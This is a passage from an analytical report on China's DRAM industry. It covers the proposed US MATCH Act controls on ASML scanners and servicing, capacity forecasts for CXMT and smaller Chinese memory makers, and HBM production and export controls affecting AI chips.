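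The US government would have 60 days after the bill became law to list the machines and fabs, and 150 days to persuade other supplier countries to adopt equivalent controls. It would then apply American rules to equipment from any country that had not done so, on the legal basis that the equipment contained American parts or technology. Any amount would count. Officials could extend the 150 days once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, or as late as 28 August with the extension.

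ChinaTalk describes controls written into law as almost impossible to change, since no administration could relax them alone. But the House text would have expired after five years.

The original servicing rule covered installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting at the listed fabs, and officials were to refuse permission as a matter of policy. On 16 April the sponsors circulated a narrower draft that dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etching machines and softened the servicing rule but kept the ban on immersion scanners, as Freifeld of Reuters also reported that day. Baumgartner then offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April.

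Accounts of the Senate version conflict. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), an essay by an engineer with 30 years in the field, says the Senate version would cut off servicing of scanners already in China. ChinaTalk calls the two versions identical in substance and says the Senate's emphasizes "positive incentives" for allies more. By December the negotiators seem to have chosen the softer rule. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines, but would not face an outright ban. If officials rarely gave permission, the result for CXMT would be much the same as under a ban.

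### The bill's progress

Supporters have tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the chips bill would go into a package of amendments to the Senate's version. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed the plan for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the supporters needed.

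The MATCH Act was still a proposal on 8 December 2026. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the bill was too broad and needed changes first, so Congress might not take it up until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published that day. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was on his way to Washington to argue against it.

### The case for the bill and the objections

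Senator Ricketts, one of the bill's sponsors, called the current rules "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions" that Beijing gets around with front companies, and complained that American toolmakers face tighter limits than their Dutch and Japanese competitors (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that supports the bill, adds that no supplier country wants to be first to give up the Chinese market, so the restrictions only work if all of them act together.

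House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast made the strongest claim for the bill's effect. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), he said that China could not make its own chips without these machines and probably would not be able to "for years to come". This is plausible for scanners but much less so for etching and deposition machines, where ChinaTalk considers Chinese toolmakers already at or near the level advanced chips require.

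The Dutch government objects mainly to the way the United States would impose the controls. It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that Washington should not set export policy for Dutch companies (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*, 2026). The government planned to ask for an exemption if the bill passed. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" (People's Daily, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). The article, from Chinese state media, also mentions regulations China issued in April 2026 that allow it to retaliate against foreign laws that reach outside their own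 territory.

The ban could hurt Chinese chipmakers even if all these objections are correct. The Dutch also have a large commercial interest. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, and ASML has told investors to expect about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. ASML declined to comment on the bill when Reuters asked in April.

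### How many scanners an expansion needs

CXMT would need roughly 12 to 18 immersion scanners to add the 85,000 wafers a month of capacity that SemiAnalysis expects in 2026. This estimate assumes that a scanner exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs 80 percent of the time, for 144,000 exposures a month. If each DRAM wafer needs 20 to 30 immersion exposures, one scanner can support 4,800 to 7,200 wafers a month.

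CXMT can afford that many scanners. @lithos_graphein estimates that China has about 350 advanced scanners in operation, worth over $25 billion, or roughly $70 million each. At that price, a year's worth for CXMT would cost around $1 billion.

Supply was not much of an obstacle in 2025 either. China imported 95 DUV systems that year, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). Some may have been simpler machines that don't use immersion, and CXMT had to share the 95 with other Chinese chipmakers, but the total was several times what CXMT needed.

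Newer processes also take more scanner time per wafer. If moving from G4 to G5 raised the number of immersion exposures per wafer from 20 to 25, the same scanners could process 20 percent fewer wafers. CXMT would have to buy more scanners to maintain its wafer capacity.

### The scanners already in China

At the same rates, processing 350,000 wafers a month takes 49 to 73 immersion scanners. A ban on new sales would leave those in place, and CXMT could buy more before the ban took effect. At the 2025 pace, China would import about 39 more DUV systems in 150 days and 62 in 240 days. If CXMT got a quarter of them, it would have 10 to 16 more scanners, enough for about a year of expansion. Under the House text, officials who wanted the 90-day extension would have to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling. Tom's Hardware points out that ASML could not increase production much in that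 time, because each machine has tens of thousands of parts.

The scanners also need maintenance, so ASML stations engineers at its customers' fabs full time to calibrate machines and replace parts. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think every machine under such a ban, including the scanners, would stop working within a year, but it doubts this. Most of the field engineers are Chinese, hired locally or through contractors, and CXMT could employ them if ASML had to leave.

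Parts would be harder to replace than people. A scanner's laser wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. It is unclear whether the bill would stop them from delivering. If it did, a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply lasers instead, and other components are sold on a large unofficial market. The scanners would probably decline gradually, with fabs taking parts from some to repair others, but no one has published a good estimate of how fast.

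@lithos_graphein thinks a servicing ban would backfire. With ASML gone, Chinese toolmakers could take the scanners apart and, more importantly, collect the operating data that ASML uses to improve its designs. Chinese companies have owned ASML scanners for years without producing a commercial equivalent, so access to the hardware alone has not been enough so far. The data could help them build one, but this is an untested prediction based on experience.

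### Chinese scanners

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and SiCarrier, with its affiliate Yuliangsheng, have led China's effort to build an immersion scanner. Citrini expected SMEE to begin volume production in late 2026 or early 2027, after customer trials, and SiCarrier to have a production-ready machine in 2028. It therefore concluded that lithography would stop limiting China's output of mature logic chips and DRAM after 2028. Tom's Hardware did not expect Chinese scanners to produce meaningful amounts of DRAM before the early 2030s.

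Citrini's evidence is mostly a schedule. The companies' record supports Tom's Hardware, because neither had delivered a commercial immersion scanner by July 2026. Fabs would also need time to learn how to use the machines. A new scanner has to match ASML's in overlay as well as resolution, or the cuts in a multi-patterned layer will be misplaced.

Later that month, TrendForce relayed reports from Reuters and The Information that a state-backed company, Shanghai Aishengna, had taken over teams from both SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The company aimed to build about five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. The merger makes Citrini's separate dates for the two groups obsolete, but the new delivery targets are more specific than any information Citrini had.

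Even if Aishengna meets those targets, CXMT would not gain much soon. If the 25 scanners work half as fast as ASML's, they would support 60,000 to 90,000 wafers a month in total. A one-third share would give CXMT 20,000 to 30,000. The machines built in late 2027 would not contribute until 2028. CXMT could benefit from the Chinese machines before they are fully competitive by using them first on layers where alignment matters less and saving its ASML scanners for the difficult ones.

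Chinese fabs also have little reason to take that risk while they can buy from ASML. @lithos_graphein supports this argument with the example of Nikon, which builds immersion scanners as good as ASML's but still can't get them into advanced fabs. A sales ban would leave CXMT with no alternative to Aishengna, so the MATCH Act would probably lead to Chinese scanners making DRAM in quantity sooner. On present evidence, Chinese scanners could realistically make a small contribution in 2028 or 2029, but not support all of CXMT's growth by then. The Tom's Hardware date is more believable for that.

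### Memory cells that need less lithography

CXMT could also get more memory from its existing scanners by changing the shape of the cell. In a design called a vertical channel transistor, the transistor stands upright, with the bitline below it and the capacitor above, which reduces the cell's area from today's 6F² to 4F².

G5's cell, estimated earlier at 0.00128 square micrometres, corresponds to a smallest feature, F, of about 14.6 nanometres. An upright transistor would reduce the cell to about 0.00085 square micrometres without finer printing. To make a 6F² cell that small, CXMT would have to reduce F to 11.9 nanometres, a bigger step than a normal process generation.

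Making DRAM with vertical transistors relies less on scanners and more on etching and deposition machines, which have to form tall, narrow pillars and wrap a gate around each one. This suits China, whose toolmakers are strongest in etching and deposition. It also means that controls on etching equipment could matter to a DRAM maker almost as much as controls on scanners. 3D DRAM, a further step, would stack layers of cells and rely on etching even more.

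However, CXMT would be developing a new transistor without an established example to follow. Samsung and SK hynix have worked on upright cells for years. In these cells, charge tends to build up in the body of the transistor, where it can disturb the stored bit. The new cell also doesn't improve the circuits outside the cell array, which take up about half of a G4 chip. These designs might help CXMT in the 2030s, but they can't make up for a shortage of scanners in 2027.

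### Which expansion dates depend on new machines

A scanner takes months to install and test on trial wafers before it adds to a fab's capacity, so the scanners needed to reach 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 must already be in China. Capacity after that depends increasingly on machines that CXMT has yet to receive.

| CXMT's capacity (wafers a month) | Additional scanners, by the estimate above | Where they would come from if the MATCH Act passed at the end of 2026 |
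|---|---|---|
| 350,000 at the end of 2026 | None | Already delivered |
| 420,000 to 450,000 at the end of 2027 | 10 to 21 | Mostly bought before the deadline |
| 500,000 to 550,000 at the end of 2028 | 11 to 21 more | Stockpiles, with a few from Chinese makers |
| 950,000 in 2030 | 56 to 94 more | Chinese makers |

The MATCH Act would not affect the 2026 forecast, since even the servicing rule would not take effect until the middle of 2027. It probably wouldn't change the forecasts for the end of 2027 much either, because CXMT would have five to eight months to bring in the scanners it needs, and longer if Congress delays the bill. But CXMT could be struggling to get parts by then.

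The end of 2028 is the first date for which the law would matter a great deal, because CXMT would need most of that year's scanners to arrive after the deadline unless it had bought two years' worth early. Without a new law, CXMT could probably keep importing enough scanners to meet the SemiAnalysis and Nomura forecasts, as long as the Dutch government kept granting licences.

To reach Citrini's figure for 2030, CXMT would need far more machines than it could stockpile. With the MATCH Act in force, Aishengna would have to supply CXMT alone with 28 to 47 scanners a year in 2029 and 2030, each as fast as ASML's. Aishengna's target for all customers in 2027 is about 20.

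## What it would take for China to become the second-largest DRAM-producing country

Citrini forecasts that China will become the second-largest DRAM-producing country, but CXMT would still be smaller than SK hynix and Samsung on Citrini's 2030 figures. China can reach second place sooner than CXMT because the two larger makers are both South Korean, and Micron's DRAM fabs are spread across Taiwan, Japan and the United States.

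### The totals of 600,000 and 1.41 million

Citrini counts three smaller Chinese companies alongside CXMT. Swaysure is in Shenzhen, and JHICC is in Jinjiang, in Fujian province. The third, Wuhan's YMTC, makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. It is entering DRAM with its subsidiary XMC. The figures below, in thousands of wafers a month, come from Tom's Hardware.

| | Near-term total | 2030 |
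|---|---|---|
| CXMT | 350 | 950 |
| Swaysure | 140 | 140 |
| JHICC | 60 | 120 |
| YMTC and XMC | 50 | 200 |
| China | 600 | 1,410 |

The near-term total adds CXMT's expected capacity at the end of 2026 to the capacity of fabs that the other companies might open over the following years, so it has no single date. For 2026, Citrini counts only CXMT and YMTC, for a total of 400,000.

Swaysure and JHICC account for a third of the 600,000, and neither had reported any DRAM output when the forecast appeared. Caixin's *Memory Shortage Creates Space for China's Lesser-Known Chipmakers* (2025) describes CXMT as the only company in China able to mass-produce DRAM, and an article from May 2026 reposted on SemiWiki calls this a widely held view.

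China could still reach 600,000 fairly soon without Swaysure. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have 500,000 at the end of 2028. Adding JHICC's first 60,000 and YMTC's 50,000 would bring the country to 610,000.

### Counting by location or by owner

Both totals exclude Samsung's and SK hynix's factories in China. Samsung's large fab in Xi'an makes flash memory, so the main DRAM omission is SK hynix's fab in Wuxi, near Shanghai. It can process 180,000 to 190,000 wafers a month, according to a Korean press report reposted on SemiWiki (2026). That is about half of CXMT's expected capacity at the end of 2026.

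The Wuxi fab is also more advanced than most of CXMT's fabs. SK hynix spent two years converting it from the 1z process to 1a, which now accounts for about 90 percent of the fab's capacity. SK hynix uses EUV for 1a and can't install EUV scanners in China, so it presumably carries out the EUV steps elsewhere.

According to Tom's Hardware, 600,000 wafers a month would put China ahead of Japan, Taiwan and the United States combined. This comparison counts Micron's overseas fabs toward the countries where they stand, but doesn't count SK hynix's Wuxi fab toward China. A consistent ranking would classify every fab by location or every fab by owner. The table ranks countries both ways, using Citrini's figures for the end of 2026 in thousands of wafers a month. It assumes that SK hynix's total includes 185,000 at Wuxi, and it counts only CXMT among the Chinese companies.

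| | By location | By owner |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,125 | 1,310 |
| China | 535 | 350 |
| United States | Part of Micron's 375 | 375 |
| Taiwan | Part of Micron's 375, plus Taiwanese makers | Taiwanese makers only |
| Japan | Part of Micron's 375 | Little or none |

Counting fabs by location rather than by owner, China was almost certainly the second-largest DRAM producer before Citrini made its forecast. CXMT and the Wuxi fab together had capacity for about 450,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, when Micron had 355,000 worldwide. Taiwan could have matched China only if all of Micron's DRAM fabs had been there and Taiwanese makers such as Nanya and Winbond had capacity for another 95,000.

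If capacity is counted by the owner's country, CXMT alone would leave China in third place at the end of 2026, because it would still be 25,000 to 35,000 wafers a month behind Micron. Adding YMTC's 50,000 wafers a month would put China ahead of the United States. But Wang and colleagues expect Micron's lead over CXMT to widen again in 2027 and 2028, so China would need more capacity from its smaller makers each year to match the United States.

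The claim about Japan, Taiwan and the United States combined is harder to support, because Micron will also have grown by the time the smaller Chinese fabs open. At the end of 2027, China would have 670,000 if CXMT reached 420,000 and the other three companies filled all the capacity in the near-term total. Micron would have 475,000, so China would be ahead of the three combined unless Taiwan's own makers had nearly 200,000. Without Swaysure and JHICC, China would have 470,000, slightly less than Micron by itself.

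Measuring output in gigabits instead of wafers weakens China's position most in the ranking by owner. At the output per wafer estimated earlier, CXMT would make about 4.1 billion gigabits a month at the end of 2026 and Micron 7.9 billion. To close that gap, CXMT would need more than 300,000 extra wafers a month, more than the 250,000 that Citrini's near-term total includes for the three smaller companies. China also ranks third by revenue, and the two South Korean companies have about two-thirds of the market.

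China probably also ranks second in the amount of memory made within its borders. If a wafer from the South Korean-owned fab in Wuxi holds an amount of memory halfway between what CXMT's and Micron's wafers hold, the fab makes about 3 billion gigabits a month, over 40 percent of China's total of 7.1 billion. Micron makes slightly more than that total, but its production is spread across three countries.

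Trade statistics have the same problem. In *China's DRAM makers find opportunity as global memory supply stays tight*, an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, Wübbeke (2026) points out that much of the growth in China's memory-related exports comes from Samsung's and SK hynix's operations there, including packaging. Rising exports are therefore weak evidence that Chinese companies are catching up.

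### JHICC

Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit, or JHICC, started in 2016, the same year as CXMT. It planned to get a DRAM process from the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, which had hired engineers from Micron's Taiwanese business. Micron accused JHICC and UMC of using its trade secrets.

In October 2018 the US Commerce Department put JHICC on the Entity List, which cut it off from American equipment and support. Days later, the Justice Department announced criminal charges against JHICC, UMC and three engineers. UMC stopped working on the project, pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. JHICC settled with Micron in 2023, and a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted it in February 2024 after a non-jury trial.

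JHICC remained on the Entity List after the acquittal, and by then it had lost more than five years. In February 2026, Wübbeke judged that sanctions, patent and trade-secret disputes, and poor access to foreign suppliers had largely halted the company's development. He thought it lacked technological momentum and meaningful access to customers.

Other reports suggest that JHICC is more active. Li reported in May 2025 that it had working production lines, and TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) says it is trying to make an older type of HBM on mature processes. But TrendForce also says this work is at an early stage of testing, which is compatible with Wübbeke's view that JHICC has little to sell.

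Citrini's forecast for JHICC depends on the company filling its cleanrooms with machines. JHICC has had a site since before the sanctions, but it has lacked a competitive process and the machines to run it. Citrini expects that to change mainly because of help from CXMT.

### Swaysure

Shenzhen's government set up Swaysure in March 2022 through a state investment fund that owned all of it. Deng and Pan of the *South China Morning Post* reported in 2022 that the company had registered capital of $747 million and had recruited the former head of Elpida, a Japanese DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2012. Swaysure is now on the US Entity List.

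Citrini says Swaysure has finished building a fab with room for 140,000 wafers a month. On the day of Citrini's forecast, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) relayed a report that the electronics company Huawei was joining Swaysure and the government to build a DRAM fab in Shenzhen. The technology site tbreak traces the details to a single account on X. TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* says the project is part of an alleged network of 11 fabs that Huawei runs through state-owned companies. Huawei denies that the network exists.

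Some of the supposed news was old. According to an XDA Developers article quoted in Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?*, the figure of 140,000 had circulated before. The X account also reported that an Elpida veteran had joined as a strategist, which sounds like the hiring that Deng and Pan covered in 2022. The X account and Citrini can't be counted as two independent confirmations of Swaysure's capacity.

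According to XDA, public records indicate that Swaysure's production line is already running, which makes it less likely that the building is empty. The company has reported no output, but a line can process trial wafers for years before the company sells many chips.

Even at full capacity, Swaysure's fab might add little memory. The X account said it would start with 28-nanometre DRAM. If 28 nanometres is the literal feature size and Swaysure uses the same 6F² layout as CXMT, each cell would take up about 0.0047 square micrometres, compared with 0.0020 for CXMT's G4. If the rest of the chip were larger in the same proportion, Swaysure's 140,000 wafers would hold as much memory as about 60,000 of CXMT's.

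### YMTC's move from flash into DRAM

YMTC is the likeliest of the three to become a large DRAM maker. It already runs two fabs in Wuhan with a combined capacity of 200,000 flash wafers a month. Reuters sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's premiere memory-maker YMTC plans two additional Wuhan fabs* expect it to open three more, each with room for 100,000. The first, known as Phase 3, gets over half its equipment from Chinese suppliers, so YMTC has kept building despite joining the Entity List in December 2022. (This is less reassuring for DRAM than it sounds, because flash makers add capacity mainly by stacking more layers, and depend less on fine lithography.)

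S&P Global (2026) estimates that half of the new fab's production will be DRAM, which matches Citrini's 50,000 wafers a month. But that figure assumes the fab is running at full capacity, and Phase 3 was still under construction in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output*, based on reporting by Nikkei Asia, gives an expected start date of around 2027. In April, Li reported that YMTC had sent customers samples of low-power DRAM and was waiting for their feedback to guide its production plans. Li also cites analysts who told the *South China Morning Post* that new memory capacity takes nine to twelve months to ramp up.

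According to an estimate in the same article, China's memory makers could together add as many as 140,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2026. If CXMT added 85,000, only 55,000 would be left for everyone else, including YMTC's flash business. Citrini's figure of 50,000 wafers a month for YMTC's DRAM at the end of 2026 therefore looks about a year early. Without that DRAM capacity, China stays behind the United States in the 2026 ranking by owner.

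YMTC has plenty of money for DRAM, but its parent company's planned listing gives no sign that DRAM is its priority. In August the parent applied to raise 33 billion yuan on the Star Market, less than the 33.4 billion it had earned in the first quarter alone, according to 황 (2026), in *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진*. It planned to spend 20.8 billion on upgrading its production lines and 12.2 billion on research into flash and fast storage. 황 mentions no DRAM project, though YMTC may intend to pay for DRAM from its profits. Flash prices in the first quarter were 173 percent above their 2025 average, so YMTC would also lose a good deal of flash revenue for each cleanroom it gave to DRAM.

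Making the 200,000 DRAM wafers a month that Citrini gives for 2030 would take up two-thirds of the planned space in YMTC's three new fabs. Li reports that all three will make some DRAM. If each used half its space for DRAM, as S&P Global expects Phase 3 to do, YMTC would have capacity for 150,000 wafers a month.

### The claim that Beijing wants CXMT to share its technology

Citrini reports that China's central government is pressing CXMT to share DRAM technology with JHICC, Swaysure and XMC to relieve the domestic shortage. Citrini is so far the only source for this claim, since TweakTown and the other outlets that carried it were covering the same forecast. Nikkei's reporting points to a different route for YMTC, which had started developing its own DRAM more than two years earlier, according to one of its suppliers.

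The idea makes sense from Beijing's point of view. CXMT has a working process and more demand than it can meet, while JHICC and Swaysure have cleanrooms but no proven process. Moving CXMT's G4 process into those cleanrooms could increase wafer output sooner than building new ones. The government also has some influence over CXMT because the national chip fund is a shareholder.

CXMT has good reasons to resist sharing its process. Hefei's state funds covered years of losses while CXMT developed it, and sharing it would mainly benefit companies backed by other local governments. CXMT now also has public shareholders. All three recipients, or their parent companies, are on the Entity List, while CXMT does not appear to be, and openly helping them could give Washington a reason to add it.

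Even if CXMT were willing to share its process recipe, other companies could not use it unchanged. A recipe works with particular machines, and companies on the Entity List would have to use Chinese machines in place of some of the American ones CXMT uses, then readjust hundreds of steps. CXMT would also have to lend experienced engineers whom it needs for its own new fabs, so some of the wafers gained at JHICC would come at the expense of growth at CXMT.

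### A more cautious total for 2030

Citrini's figure of 1.41 million wafers a month would give China 54 to 61 percent of the combined capacity of Samsung and SK hynix, so South Korea would remain well ahead. That figure depends mostly on CXMT reaching 950,000. CXMT might have the buildings for this, because KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch* reports that its Shanghai site is to have two or three times the capacity of Hefei. Hefei has about 200,000, so Shanghai would have 400,000 to 600,000. The top of that range would be just enough to raise CXMT's total from 350,000 to 950,000, but CXMT would still have to obtain the machines.

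A more cautious estimate starts with Reuters' figure of 600,000 for CXMT's known projects. It adds 150,000 at YMTC, 60,000 at JHICC and nothing at Swaysure, for a total of 810,000. If capacity is counted by location, the Wuxi fab would raise the total to about 1 million, and China would comfortably keep second place.

If capacity is counted by owner, China's lead over Micron at the end of 2030 would be only 20,000 wafers a month. This assumes that Micron reaches the 590,000 that Wang and colleagues forecast for the end of 2028 and then adds 100,000 a year, which would bring it to 790,000. A delay at either JHICC or YMTC could therefore leave China third.

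## High-bandwidth memory and China's supply of AI chips

HBM takes up less than a tenth of CXMT's wafers, but China's output of advanced AI processors depends heavily on it. Chinese factories can make far more processor chips than the available HBM can support. As of late November 2026, no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

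### How makers build an HBM stack

A stack usually has 8 or 12 DRAM chips on top of a base chip, which passes data between them and the processor. An HBM3E stack, the type CXMT is now working on, has 1,024 data connections that each carry up to 9.6 billion bits a second. Together they carry about 1.2 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. An ordinary DDR5 module has 64 data connections. HBM's extra connections only work if they are very short, so the stack sits right beside the processor, on a shared layer of silicon wiring.

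Building a stack takes several steps that ordinary DRAM doesn't need:

1. The fab makes DRAM chips on a wafer, leaving room on each chip for thousands of vertical connections.
2. An etching machine cuts narrow holes deep into the silicon, and other machines line them with insulation and fill them with copper. Engineers call these connections through-silicon vias.
3. The fab glues the wafer to a carrier for support and grinds its back down until it is about 50 micrometres thick, roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper. This exposes the far ends of the vias.
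4. After adding tiny solder bumps and testing the chips, the maker cuts the wafer up and keeps the chips that work.
5. A bonding machine stacks the chips, and heat melts the solder to join them.

Makers bond the layers in two main ways. They can press and heat each chip in turn, with adhesive film between the layers, or melt the solder in the whole stack at once and then fill the gaps with resin. Wang and colleagues could not tell which method CXMT uses. They expect packaging to be relatively manageable for the company, because it works with experienced Chinese firms such as Tongfu Microelectronics and export controls affect this stage less. Stacking is harder, and they consider it CXMT's main obstacle in HBM. Thin chips crack and warp, and heat builds up between them.

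One bad layer can ruin a stack. Power and signals for the upper chips pass through the chips below, so a cracked chip or a failed joint can cut off other layers, and the maker can't take the stack apart to repair the fault. Spare vias rescue only some stacks.

Each added layer raises the risk that a stack will fail. If each layer has a probability p of being added without a fault, a stack of n layers works with a probability of pⁿ. Wang and colleagues assume that 70 percent of CXMT's 8-high stacks survive assembly, which implies a success rate of 95.6 percent per layer. At that rate, only 59 percent of 12-high stacks would survive. The real figure would probably be lower, since taller stacks need thinner chips.

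For the same reason, makers test the chips before stacking them. Wang and colleagues put the yield of CXMT's HBM chips at about 35 percent. If CXMT stacked eight untested chips at a time, all eight would work in about one stack in 4,400.

### Why a wafer of HBM holds about a third as many bits

SK hynix's HBM3E chip stores 24 gigabits in roughly 120 square millimetres, or 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, while its ordinary PC chip on the same 1b process stores 0.42 gigabits per square millimetre. The vias and the extra circuits that move data to many connections at once account for part of the difference. SK hynix's HBM yield is about 70 percent, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). If its ordinary chips yield 90 percent, an HBM wafer gives about 37 percent as many usable bits as an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues put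 the figure at less than a third.

Larger chips are also more likely to contain defects. If defects are randomly distributed, a process that yields 80 percent on CXMT's 67-square-millimetre PC chip would yield about 69 percent on a chip of 110 square millimetres. Size alone therefore can't explain CXMT's estimated yield of 35 percent. Wang and colleagues also point to HBM's tougher performance requirements, which a chip good enough for a PC may not meet.

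### Why AI processors need HBM

A chatbot writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. For each new token, the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers set during training. If the weights take up 80 gigabytes, a processor with 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth can read them 50 times a second. With 1.6 terabytes a second, it can read them 20 times. The processor can serve many users on each pass, but memory bandwidth still limits the speed of each answer.

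Huawei's main AI processor of 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with different memory bandwidths. The research group Epoch AI thinks the version with slower memory, the 950PR, uses something close to LPDDR, the memory in phones. Huawei designed it for reading a user's prompt, which takes more calculation per byte of memory read than generating the response. The 950DT has the same processor chips with faster memory, and Huawei scheduled it for the last quarter of 2026.

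Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026. About 750,000 are 950PRs, which don't need HBM. Another 510,000 use foreign HBM, mostly from old stocks, and only about 240,000 use HBM made in China. CXMT's ordinary memory therefore also matters to AI. The 950PRs need 96 million gigabytes in total, which CXMT could make from about 62,000 ordinary wafers, or roughly a week's production.

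The processor chips are easier for China to make in quantity. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025) that the contract chipmaker SMIC could supply millions of Ascend chips with at most 20,000 wafers a month. They expected a shortage of HBM to limit Huawei to about 300,000 of its older Ascend 910C processors in 2026, but thought Huawei could make over 5 million with enough HBM. Huawei has done better than the lower figure, largely by using memory other than HBM for half its processors.

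The shortage had affected AI chip prices by the autumn. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised theirs by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose, Reuters reported. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon's sales also fell short of expectations as its chip supply tightened.

### What the December 2024 controls forbid

The United States requires companies to have a licence to sell China HBM above a certain memory bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* gives the threshold as 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3E stack that runs at 1.2 terabytes a second and covers 120 square millimetres has a density of about 10, five times the limit.

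Patel and colleagues describe the controls as covering memory more advanced than HBM2E, a type two generations older than HBM3E. Wang and colleagues say the controls cover HBM2E as well. An HBM2E stack with a bandwidth of 410 gigabytes a second and an area of 110 square millimetres has a bandwidth density of 3.7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which supports Wang and colleagues' description.

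Officials normally refuse licences for sales to Chinese companies. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) calls this a "presumption of denial" and says that companies based outside China and other restricted countries can generally expect approval. The controls also cover some HBM made abroad, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Seeks to Further Strengthen Export Controls Targeting China’s Advanced Semiconductor Industry*. This matters because Samsung and SK hynix make most of the world's HBM in South Korea.

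BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* makes an exception for memory with a density below 3.3. Only exporters headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries can use it, and other conditions apply. Without the exception the limit is 2, although The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* describes 3.3 as the general limit for HBM exports to China.

The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, and exporters had until 31 December to comply with most of it, according to BIS (2024). Chinese companies used the time to stock up. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in total, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at roughly eight each. Samsung shipped 7 million of the stacks between the announcement and the deadline. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. Some foreign HBM still reaches China, but Reuters reports that it can cost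 several times the normal price.

The controls therefore did little to limit Chinese AI processors in 2025 but limited them much more in 2026. They also gave CXMT a home market where its strongest competitors can't legally sell.

### How many wafers CXMT uses for HBM

The table sets SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's HBM wafers beside its estimates of the company's total capacity, in thousands of wafers a month.

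| End of year | HBM | All DRAM | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 | 265 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30 | 350 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55 | 420 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100 | 500 | 20% |

In February 2026, Zuhair's *China's Largest Memory Manufacturer, CXMT, Plans to Allocate a "Large Chunk"* relayed a much higher figure from the Korean newspaper MK, which reported that CXMT planned to use 20 percent of its production, about 60,000 wafers a month, for HBM3. SemiAnalysis doesn't expect CXMT to reach 60,000 wafers until early 2028, or 20 percent until the end of that year.

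The MK figure describes a plan, while SemiAnalysis's June forecast accounts for the problems CXMT was having. Wang and colleagues checked their estimate against the company's filings, which show almost no revenue from HBM. CXMT would also need more equipment to convert ordinary lines to HBM, and Patel and colleagues found in 2025 that it had not yet installed enough. The 60,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to 2026, though it may reflect what CXMT hopes to achieve.

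### What was in production by late 2026

CXMT has repeatedly missed expected dates for HBM. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that the company aimed to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had not placed orders for mass production. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to make 8-high HBM3 reliably. They saw a growing chance that it would skip HBM3 for HBM3E, because customers would want something more competitive by 2027.

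CXMT seems to have moved on to HBM3E. In late August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making it in small quantities. Tom's Hardware described this as risk production, or making early batches before customers have approved the product. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, were testing the memory and could use it in commercial products in 2027.

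Reuters gave a less optimistic account on 28 October, citing two people familiar with the matter. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of its chips met specifications. One of the people said that in tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3. CXMT had also sent customers a second version with changes meant to improve yield.

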